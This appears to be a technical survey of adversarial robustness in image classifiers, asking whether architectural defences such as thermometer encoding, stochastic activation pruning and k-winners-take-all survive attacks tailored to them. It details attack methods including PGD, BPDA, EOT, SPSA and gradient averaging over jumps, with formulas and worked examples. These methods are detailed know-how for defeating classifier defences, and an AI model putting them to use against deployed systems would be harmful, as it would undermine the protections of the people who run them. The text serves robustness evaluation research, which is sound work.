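# Do architectural changes that improve adversarial robustness survive attacks tailored to the new architecture?

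## What it means for an architecture to resist attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker changes the picture so little that a person would still give it the original label, but the network gives it a different one. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack because the attacker changes the input to a trained model and does not interfere with its training.

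Many defences change the network's architecture, meaning the function the network computes, including its layers, wiring, activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers) and any internal noise. Such a defence often scores well against the usual attacks, but much of the gain can disappear when someone designs an attack for the new network. Discussing whether the gain survives is hard without a few definitions, because nearly every robustness score depends on who was attacking and how.

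### The attacker's limits

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example x′ as an input that is close to an image x but that the network labels incorrectly. The threat model specifies how close x′ must be, along with what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend that the threat model also state the attacker's goal, because forcing one particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label.

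The strict standard for testing a defence is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the weights. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy will learn how the system works. A defence may use fresh random numbers that the attacker cannot predict, but the attacker knows their distribution.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the threat model allows. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 numbers at once, each independently, and a person looking at an altered photograph of a frog would still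 see a frog. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but 0.0% under attack at 8/255.

Real attackers do not follow such a rule, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They defend it because a network that fails here will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The problem is also precise, and in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe even this "toy" version as largely unsolved.

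Researchers want to know the share of test images for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly, which is called the robust accuracy under that attack. This figure can be higher than the true share, because the attack may miss adversarial examples, but it can't be lower, because every adversarial example the attack finds is real.

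### Projected gradient descent

The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

In the formula, L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. θ is the network's weights, which the attacker does not change. The gradient ∇ₓL measures, for each of the 3,072 colour values, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that value were raised. The function sgn keeps only the direction, plus or minus. α is the step size. S is the set of alterations within the budget, and Π clips any value outside it back to the edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget.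 Ordinary training also follows gradients, but it changes the weights to lower the loss rather than the pixels to raise it.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide convolutional network to resist attack and measured 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. With the same weights, accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single step that used the full budget, 50.0% under seven steps of 2 levels each, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

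They also tested whether PGD was missing much better adversarial examples. For a handful of images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The evidence is good, but it comes from fairly conventional convolutional networks. The experiment would have to be repeated for a network with a different kind of loss surface.

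The same paper turned the attack into a training method, adversarial training, by posing a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the alteration δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that keep the average loss low on the altered inputs. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures and updates the weights on the altered versions. The theorem that justifies this shortcut does not strictly apply, because these networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

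Adversarial training does not change the architecture, but the architecture still affects how well it works. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training worked on the same networks. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

### Architecture, training and filters

A defender can change a classifier's architecture, its training, or its input. Changing the architecture changes the function f, while changing the training data or the loss changes only the weights that f ends up with. To change the input, the defender puts a filter g before the unchanged classifier, for instance one that removes noise or compresses the picture, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)).

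Written like that, the filter is just another first layer, and an attacker has no reason to treat it separately from the rest of the network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) advises attacking the full defence, including any pre-processing. Thermometer encoding could be called either a filter or a new input layer. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000, and the network takes this longer input. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% they list for adversarial training without the encoding.

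The effects of architecture and training are hard to separate because a new architecture usually needs new weights. If the retraining also used more data or a longer schedule, the comparison no longer isolates the architecture.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD has settings, and a careless choice makes a network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that needs no tuning. Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

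1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, and at fixed checkpoints it halves the step if the loss has stopped rising often enough, then resumes from the best point so far.
2. The same algorithm with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives each class.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label.
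4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per picture, and needs only the network's output scores.

A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, so later attacks need only run on the survivors.

The second loss deserves a word, because it repairs a failure that is easy to cause by accident. Multiply all of a network's logits by a thousand and every label stays the same. But the usual cross-entropy loss then becomes so flat that its gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. The replacement is

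$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

where c is the logit of the correct class, w is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Any common factor cancels. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.) On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, the cross-entropy attack left 79.67% and the new loss left 41.16%.

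Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and 13 were lower by more than ten percentage points. They still offered AutoAttack only as a minimal test for a new defence.

RobustBench applies this test to models that researchers submit. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lists each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture, and whether training used extra data. It also lists the best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest reported under any attack. It flags entries where AutoAttack may be unreliable, and its admission rules exclude some designs that defeat standard attacks by construction. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The leading CIFAR-10 entry, a very large convolutional network trained with 300 million additional synthetic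 images, is 73.71% accurate under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first.

### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that the architecture resisted that particular attack. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs just one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. They therefore ask that every defence paper include an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of it, and is restricted only by the threat model. "Tailored attack" means the same thing in this report.

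With a change of architecture there is an extra difficulty, and a little arithmetic brings it out. Call the true robust accuracy of a network R. A given attack measures M = R + e, where e is the share of pictures that do have an adversarial example within the budget which the attack did not find. Now compare an old network with a new one under the same attack:

$$M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} = (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}) + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

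The left side is the gain that the defence paper reports. The first bracket is the real gain in robustness, and the second is how much less effective the attack became when the network changed. The measurement can't separate the two. Keeping the attack fixed can therefore cause the error, even though it seems like good experimental practice. Carlini and colleagues warn that the standard attacks were developed on standard networks, and that any change to the architecture is likely to affect how well they work.

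AutoAttack's results show that changing the activation function can make the weakest of its four attacks the strongest. On the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack leaves accuracy at 53.10%, while the three gradient-based attacks each leave it between 44% and 45%. On a network with the k-winners-take-all activation, which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero, Square Attack lowers accuracy the most, to 20.44%. The two PGD variants leave it at 39.99% and 32.34%, and FAB finds no adversarial examples.

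A tailored attack reduces the error e but may not bring it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. All thirteen proved substantially less robust than claimed. The inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that tailoring attacks cannot be automated. Only a certificate, a proof that no alteration within the budget changes the answer, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

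New papers continue to make architectural claims of this form. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a plug-in module to standard networks and reports a gain of 4.99% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The tests include PGD, other gradient attacks and AutoAttack, all of which are years older than the module. An attack on the module itself could affect a gain like this in one of three ways.

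An architecture's apparent robustness can vanish under a different attack. The k-winners-take-all network had a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack with thirty restarts reduced it to 7.40%. The drop was smaller for MeanSparse, an operator that simplifies a trained network's internal features. Adding it to the leading network on RobustBench raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that accounted for the operator reduced this to 73.10%, which is lower than the unmodified network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

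A defence's measured robustness can shrink under an attack tailored to it. Defense-GAN, which is strictly a filter rather than an architectural change, replaces each picture of a handwritten digit with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 55%. Even this remaining accuracy is poor support for the idea behind the defence, because by their analysis a perfect version of the filter would have scored 0%, and the real one resisted the attack partly because it works imperfectly.

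A gain from a new architecture can also survive attack. A redesigned convolutional network, RaWideResNet-70-16, scores 71.07% on RobustBench, against 70.69% for a conventional WideResNet-70-16 also trained with 50 million synthetic images. The best-known figure for each network is the same as its AutoAttack figure. These results are consistent with a small real gain, but they would look the same if nobody had yet tried very hard to break either network.

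## How an architecture can hide its gradients

PGD alters an image by following the gradient of the loss. If a new layer makes that gradient zero, random or misleading, PGD stops finding adversarial examples and the measured robust accuracy goes up, even though the network may be as easy to fool as before. Most of the apparent robustness gains from new architectures arise this way.

The name for this state, gradient masking, comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applied it to any technique that leaves a model without useful gradients. One such technique replaces the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training picture and has no gradient. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of attacks on classifiers that run on quantum computers, still describes masking as an incomplete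 defence.

Training can cause gradient masking if the weights end up in a state where the gradients point the wrong way. A design can also make masking unavoidable. Athalye and colleagues call the result obfuscated gradients and found three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, and vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit over a very long computation.

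### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A gradient shatters when some layer has no useful slope. Rounding, thresholds and JPEG compression cause this, as does the k-winners-take-all activation, whose inventors designed it to mask gradients. Ordinary computer arithmetic can have the same effect in an undefended network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, found gradients of zero in two standard convolutional networks after normal training. Limited numerical precision caused this because the networks were so confident, and a modified version of the difference of logits ratio loss restored the gradients.

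A computer finds the gradient by running the picture forwards through the network, then working backwards from the loss and multiplying by the slopes of each layer in turn. If one layer has slope zero, the whole product is zero, so a single flat layer is enough to hide the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose the network is a chain of layers f¹ to fⁿ and layer fⁱ is the one without a useful slope. The attacker picks a smooth function s that gives roughly the same outputs as fⁱ, and computes

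$$\nabla_x L \approx J_1^\top \cdots J_{i-1}^\top \; J_s^\top \; J_{i+1}^\top \cdots J_n^\top \, \nabla_{f} L$$

Each J is the matrix of slopes of one layer, and Jₛ takes the place of the useless slopes of layer i. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the current picture through the real network, including the awkward layer, and keep every layer's output.
2. Work backwards from the loss, using the slopes of s at layer i and the true slopes everywhere else.
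3. Take a PGD step along the resulting gradient and clip the picture back into the budget.
4. Run the real network on the new picture. If the label is still correct, start again from step 1.

When the awkward layer is a filter g that changes the picture only a little, the identity function will do as the stand-in. Its slope is 1, so the attacker simply takes the classifier's gradient at the filtered picture:

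$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

A classifier with one input shows the effect. It rounds x to the nearest 0.01 and then computes the score 1 − 20x, and the label is correct as long as the score is positive. The attacker starts at x = 0.03, where the score is 0.4, and may change x by up to 0.03. Rounding makes the score a step function of x, and x = 0.03 lies in the middle of a step, where the true gradient is zero. PGD started from this point therefore does not move, and the evaluation would count the input as robust.

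If the attacker replaces rounding with the identity in the backward pass, the estimated slope of the score is −20. The attacker wants a lower score and therefore raises x. In steps of 0.01, x goes to 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, and the score falls to 0.2, 0 and −0.2. At 0.06, x is within the budget and the label is wrong. Smaller steps also work. A step of 0.004 takes x to 0.034, which still rounds to 0.03, so the score stays at 0.4. But the estimated slope is still −20, so the attack continues, and at the seventh step x reaches 0.058 with a score of −0.2.

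BPDA usually needs more steps than PGD on a smooth network, because its gradients are slightly inaccurate. The attacker also has to keep the real layer in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

Choosing the stand-in takes judgement. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild a picture before classifying it. One, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but badly against BPDA and black-box attacks, which is the usual pattern for masking. Against another, CRDR, attacks using the true gradient were the strongest or close to it, so masking could not explain all of its robustness. Even with CRDR, a learned stand-in sometimes beat the true gradient at a large budget of 16/255, which shows that a layer's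 gradient can be well defined and still be a poor guide to finding adversarial examples.

### Thermometer encoding

Under thermometer encoding, a small rise in a colour value either leaves its row of ones and zeros unchanged or flips an entry, so the gradient shatters. One explanation of adversarial examples is that networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. The encoding was meant to break that linearity, not to hide gradients. Buckman, Roy and colleagues reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that it raised the best accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

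PGD could not run directly on the ones and zeros of the encoded input, so "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" introduced a new attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent, and also used it for adversarial training. This defence had therefore faced a tailored attack before publication, but the attack was weak.

Athalye and colleagues attacked it again with BPDA. For an encoding with l levels, entry k of the row is 1 if the colour value x is above k/l and 0 otherwise. Their stand-in replaces that jump with a ramp:

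$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1)$$

The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Under the inventors' attack | Under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

On its own, the encoding gave no measurable protection. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half the perturbation budget. With adversarial training, the thermometer network's accuracy under attack was 17 points below that of an ordinary adversarially trained network, probably because it had trained only on examples that the weak attack could find. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in many later defences that combined a new component with adversarial training. A layer that masks gradients can therefore make adversarial training less effective, as well as making the robustness test less reliable.

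The original results contained a warning sign. A white-box attack with full knowledge of the thermometer network left its accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some networks use new random numbers each time they run, for example to drop units or add noise. An attacker who computes one gradient gets the slope for that run's numbers, and the next run will use different ones.

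The remedy is to attack the average. If r stands for the random numbers and f_r for the network that results from them, then

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker runs the network n times on the same image at each PGD step, averages the n gradients, and moves along the average. The attacker only has to draw new random numbers from the same distribution, not predict the ones the network will use.

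PGD uses only the sign of the slope, and averaging over many runs makes that sign more reliable. Suppose a pixel's average slope is 1, but the slope in a single run varies around it with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation follows a bell curve, one run gives the right sign about 58% of the time, while the average of 100 runs gives it about 98% of the time.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make an object that a classifier would get wrong from any angle. They averaged gradients over simulated viewpoints, lighting and printing errors, then 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. An attacker can't control the camera angle or a network's internal noise, so the same method works on both.

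One defence resizes each picture at random and adds a random border before classification. Its inventors tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, which left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which samples combinations during the attack, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

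### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. Their reasoning came from game theory, where a player facing an opponent who knows the strategy often does best to randomise. After each layer, the method keeps a random selection of the units and sets the others to zero. It makes r draws with replacement, and the chance of drawing unit j is proportional to the size of its output hⱼ:

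$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad h_j \;\rightarrow\; \frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^{r}} \;\text{ if drawn at least once, otherwise } 0$$

The denominator is the probability that the unit survives, so dividing by it keeps the unit's average output unchanged. For example, in a layer with outputs 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the largest unit survives 87% of the time, with its output scaled up to 4.6. The smallest survives 34% of the time, with its output scaled up to 2.9.

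Pruning needs no retraining, so Dhillon and colleagues could test the same weights with and without it, which isolates the effect of the architecture better than most comparisons do. Pruning lowered a small network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under an iterative attack that could change each colour value by up to 4 levels, accuracy fell to 31.0% without pruning but only to 76.7% with it. The attack averaged ten gradients at each step, so it was already a form of EOT.

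But when Dhillon and colleagues computed the adversarial examples on the unmodified network and applied them to the pruned one, its accuracy fell to 50.8%, so the attack that took the pruning into account was the weaker of the two. They attributed this to the noise in iterative attacks on a pruned network and the amount of computation those attacks need. They had also tried adding random noise to the weights or to the units' outputs, which did not help, and they did not explain why pruning did. One plausible reason is that the formula divides by each unit's survival probability. That probability is close to zero for a unit with a very small output, so the division makes the gradient explode in the backward pass.

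Athalye and colleagues worked around these exploding gradients and averaged ten gradients per step. They reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0% at 0.031. But according to the *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), they had attacked a faulty, weaker copy of the defence, and their attack does not work on the real one. Against the real defence, a white-box attack that aimed at particular wrong labels succeeded less than half the time, while a transfer attack succeeded 70% of the time.

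A different use of BPDA did break the pruning defence, reducing its accuracy to 0.1%. The attacker prunes in the forward pass, as the defence does, but computes the backward pass as if no unit had been pruned. The original conclusion about pruning was therefore right, although the evidence for it was wrong. Attacking a random defence can require BPDA as well as averaging, so the three kinds of obfuscated gradient only suggest which attack to try first. According to the erratum, BPDA can also make an attack less effective, so it is worth trying the attack with and without it.

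### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a loop, feeding the output of one computation into the next. To find the gradient, the computer goes back through every round and multiplies the slopes together, so the result can be too small or too large for PGD to use. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.9 per round shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold.

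Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by changing the variable they search over, which they call reparameterisation. Suppose a loop g turns the input x into a cleaned-up version, and the classifier f labels the result. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone:

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \;\text{ for all } z$$

The attacker then searches over z, following the gradient of f(h(z)), and never has to differentiate the loop.

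Defense-GAN fits this scheme well because its loop searches among the outputs of a generative network. The attacker can use that network as h and look for a z whose image is close to the original but gets the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues found such images every time, with an average change only 1.46 times as large as the one needed to fool the undefended classifier. The real loop is imprecise and shifts these images, so the researchers had to use BPDA instead to attack the actual system.

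BPDA is often simpler for loops too. PixelDefend changes an image pixel by pixel, moving it towards a nearby image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ruled out an attack on the whole system, partly because the gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues treated the entire procedure as the identity in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%.

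### The 2018 survey

These attacks come from Athalye and colleagues' survey of the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The survey covered all nine accepted papers whose defences claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly.

| Defence | Test pictures | Kind of gradient problem | Accuracy left |
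|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Compression, cropping and similar filters | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring pictures | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% (0.1% after the correction) |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
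| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

The budgets differ between rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences, but the two whose claims held up were both kinds of adversarial training. Thermometer encoding and activation pruning, the two closest to architectural changes, had accuracy at or near zero when used on their own.

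Nine papers from one year are a small sample, and few researchers tested for masking at the time, though many now do. *DRIFT* (2025) tested its own randomised filters against BPDA and EOT, and *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector made of spiking neurons, compared transfer attacks with white-box ones to rule out masking.

### Why the adversarial examples are still there

Whether a picture has an adversarial example depends only on how the network labels the pictures within the budget. Following the gradient is one way to search those pictures, and removing the gradient doesn't change their labels.

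Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) give a clear example in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The last step of a classifier usually turns the logits into probabilities. If that step instead gives the top class a 1 and every other class a 0, all pictures keep their labels, so the network has the same adversarial examples as before. But its output is now flat almost everywhere, so PGD on that output fails. The researchers call the gap between a model's true vulnerability and what an attack finds "obscurity". Measured in accuracy, this gap is the error e from the previous section.

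An attacker can get around the missing gradient by using another model's gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes how to train a substitute network on the target's labels, compute adversarial examples on the substitute, and use them on the target. After 800 queries, this attack made a digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the altered pictures. It also worked on networks with defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the gradients around the training pictures. A one-step attack computed on the distilled network failed, but the same attack computed on a substitute succeeded because the substitute's gradients had not been flattened.

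Attacks that borrow gradients from another model can miss adversarial examples, though. Uesato and colleagues tested a denoising network placed in front of an ImageNet classifier. Adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone left 75% accuracy, but PGD on the two networks together, whose gradient was available, reduced it to 0%.

The other way round a missing gradient is to measure the slope by trial. Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which needs only the network's output scores. It picks a random direction v in which every pixel goes up or down by the same small amount δ, and compares the attacker's objective J on either side of the current picture:

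$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

The attacker averages this estimate over many random directions and then steps as in PGD. The method can work where the true gradient fails because δ is not infinitely small, but δ must be large enough that the two points being compared lie on different steps of the staircase. In the rounding example with δ = 0.01, the score is 0.2 at x = 0.04 and 0.6 at x = 0.02, so the estimated slope is −0.4/0.02 = −20, the same value that BPDA gave. With δ = 0.001, both points round to 0.03 and the estimate is zero again.

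SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% under its strongest original attack to 10%, and that of JPEG compression on ImageNet from 15% to 0%. Neither attack needed a stand-in or any analysis of the defence's gradients. Uesato and colleagues also tried SPSA on an adversarially trained network, which they did not expect to mask its gradients. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under the gradient attack, and only 0.2% of images had an adversarial example that SPSA found and the gradient attack missed. Where the gradient is informative, trial and error adds little and takes far more computation.

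The computation an attack requires can also hide adversarial examples. Each SPSA step on PixelDefend runs PixelDefend's slow clean-up procedure many times, and Uesato and colleagues suspected that a longer run would have found more adversarial examples than the 10% figure reflects. Athalye and colleagues do not count such slowness as a defence, because a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one and still succeeds.

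## Discontinuous and sparse activation functions

Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU has a kink at zero but no jump, so a small enough change in the image causes only a small change in the logits, and PGD can follow the gradient. Discontinuous activation functions put jumps throughout the network, which are harder for an attacker to work around than a single rounding step at the input.

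### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, did this on purpose. Their k-winners-take-all activation, k-WTA for short, ranks all the outputs y of a layer together:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest outputs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because layers differ in size, the designer chooses a sparsity ratio γ. A layer with N outputs then keeps γN of them, rounded down, and the rest of the network is unchanged. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 10,000 outputs keeps 1,000.

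Suppose a layer produces 5.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, and k is 2. The next layer receives 5.0, 3.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change in the image raises the third output to 3.1, the next layer receives 5.0, 0, 3.1 and 0. For a unit in that layer with weights of 2 and −1 on the second and third inputs, their combined contribution falls from 6.0 to −3.1, and nearly all of the fall happens when the third output overtakes the second. That unit may in turn enter or leave the top k in its own layer, so the jump can grow from layer to layer. A smaller γ makes the jumps larger, because the outputs near the cutoff are then larger.

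Xiao and colleagues wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated". They knew that attackers had beaten earlier defences that hid gradients, but they argued that theirs was different because there is no gradient at a jump for an attacker to recover. They knew of no smooth stand-in for k-WTA that would make BPDA work. Even if someone found one, they expected its errors to build up from layer to layer and defeat the attack.

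They also proved that the jumps lie close together. Take a layer with m inputs, l outputs and random weights, and a number β between 0 and 1. If, for a large enough constant C,

$$l \;\ge\; C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

then with high probability the set of winners at an input x differs from the set at every input x′ that is far enough from x. "Far enough" means that the part of the change at right angles to x, relative to the length of x, has a square of at least β. (Changes along x itself don't count, because they scale all the outputs alike and leave the ranking as it was.) So the wider the layer, the smaller the change that reshuffles the winners. The theorem supports the claim that a gradient computed at x is valid only very close to x. It is about winners, though, not labels, and a network can have jumps all around a picture and still give the wrong label on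 many of the pieces between them.

Xiao and colleagues found that a network full of jumps trains well, even though training also follows gradients. A change to the weights alters the winners for only a few training images, so the jumps nearly vanish in the loss, which is summed over all the images. Only networks with γ below 0.2 learned slowly, so for those the researchers started with a larger γ and lowered it in small steps, training briefly after each one.

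They then compared k-WTA with ReLU in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget just under 8/255. They used ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES, which trades off accuracy on clean images against stability under attack, and "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation than the standard version. The accuracies under attack in the table are the lowest across five attacks, with γ = 0.1.

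| Training | ReLU, clean | k-WTA, clean | ReLU, attacked | k-WTA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.3% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 78.9% | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Free adversarial | 82.6% | 78.4% | 41.6% | 49.1% |

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the gain with adversarial training was twice as large, from 42.7% to 56.9%. Xiao and colleagues took the consistent gains as a sign that the benefit was general, but a flaw in the attacks would also have produced them, since all k-WTA networks are discontinuous.

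### Averaging over the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues found several gaps in these tests. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Two of them minimised a different distance measure from the one in the threat model. None queried the network's outputs directly.

The main evidence against gradient masking was a set of transfer attacks. Xiao and colleagues computed adversarial examples on other networks, including an independently trained copy of the target, and these fooled the k-WTA network less often than white-box attacks did. If the network were masking its gradients, the transfer attacks would be expected to succeed more often than the white-box ones. But transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture and different starting weights can develop quite different internal features. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best transfer attacks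 typically succeed less than half the time. An attack with that success rate can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy, even if the claim is false.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of attacks that do not use the target's gradients, singled out k-WTA for the same reason. If the original claim held, k-WTA would be the first defence in which gradient masking also stopped black-box attackers. The original tests did not include an attacker who has the training data and can query the network. Square Attack queries the network, and its success against k-WTA on RobustBench refutes the claim.

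Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated without steady progress, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then moved an image in a random direction, changing it by at most 0.1%, and plotted the correct class's lead over the runner-up. The lead stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed roughly constant again. The gradient at any point therefore describes only the plateau around that point. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, so PGD has to cross many plateaus, and the slope of the first does not predict the slopes of the rest or the jumps between them.

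Their solution was to average the gradient over a neighbourhood:

$$g(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_j),y)+\nabla_x L(f(x-\delta_j),y)\Big], \qquad \delta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Each δⱼ is a pattern of random noise with a standard deviation σ of 8/255, which the attacker adds to the picture once and subtracts from it once. M, the number of noisy copies, was 20,000. The factor in front doesn't affect PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient estimate. The method is similar to EOT, but a k-WTA network contains no randomness, so the attacker has to supply some. The copies land on different plateaus, so their peculiarities tend to cancel, leaving the trend across the whole neighbourhood. Training succeeds for a similar reason, since it adds up the loss over many pictures.

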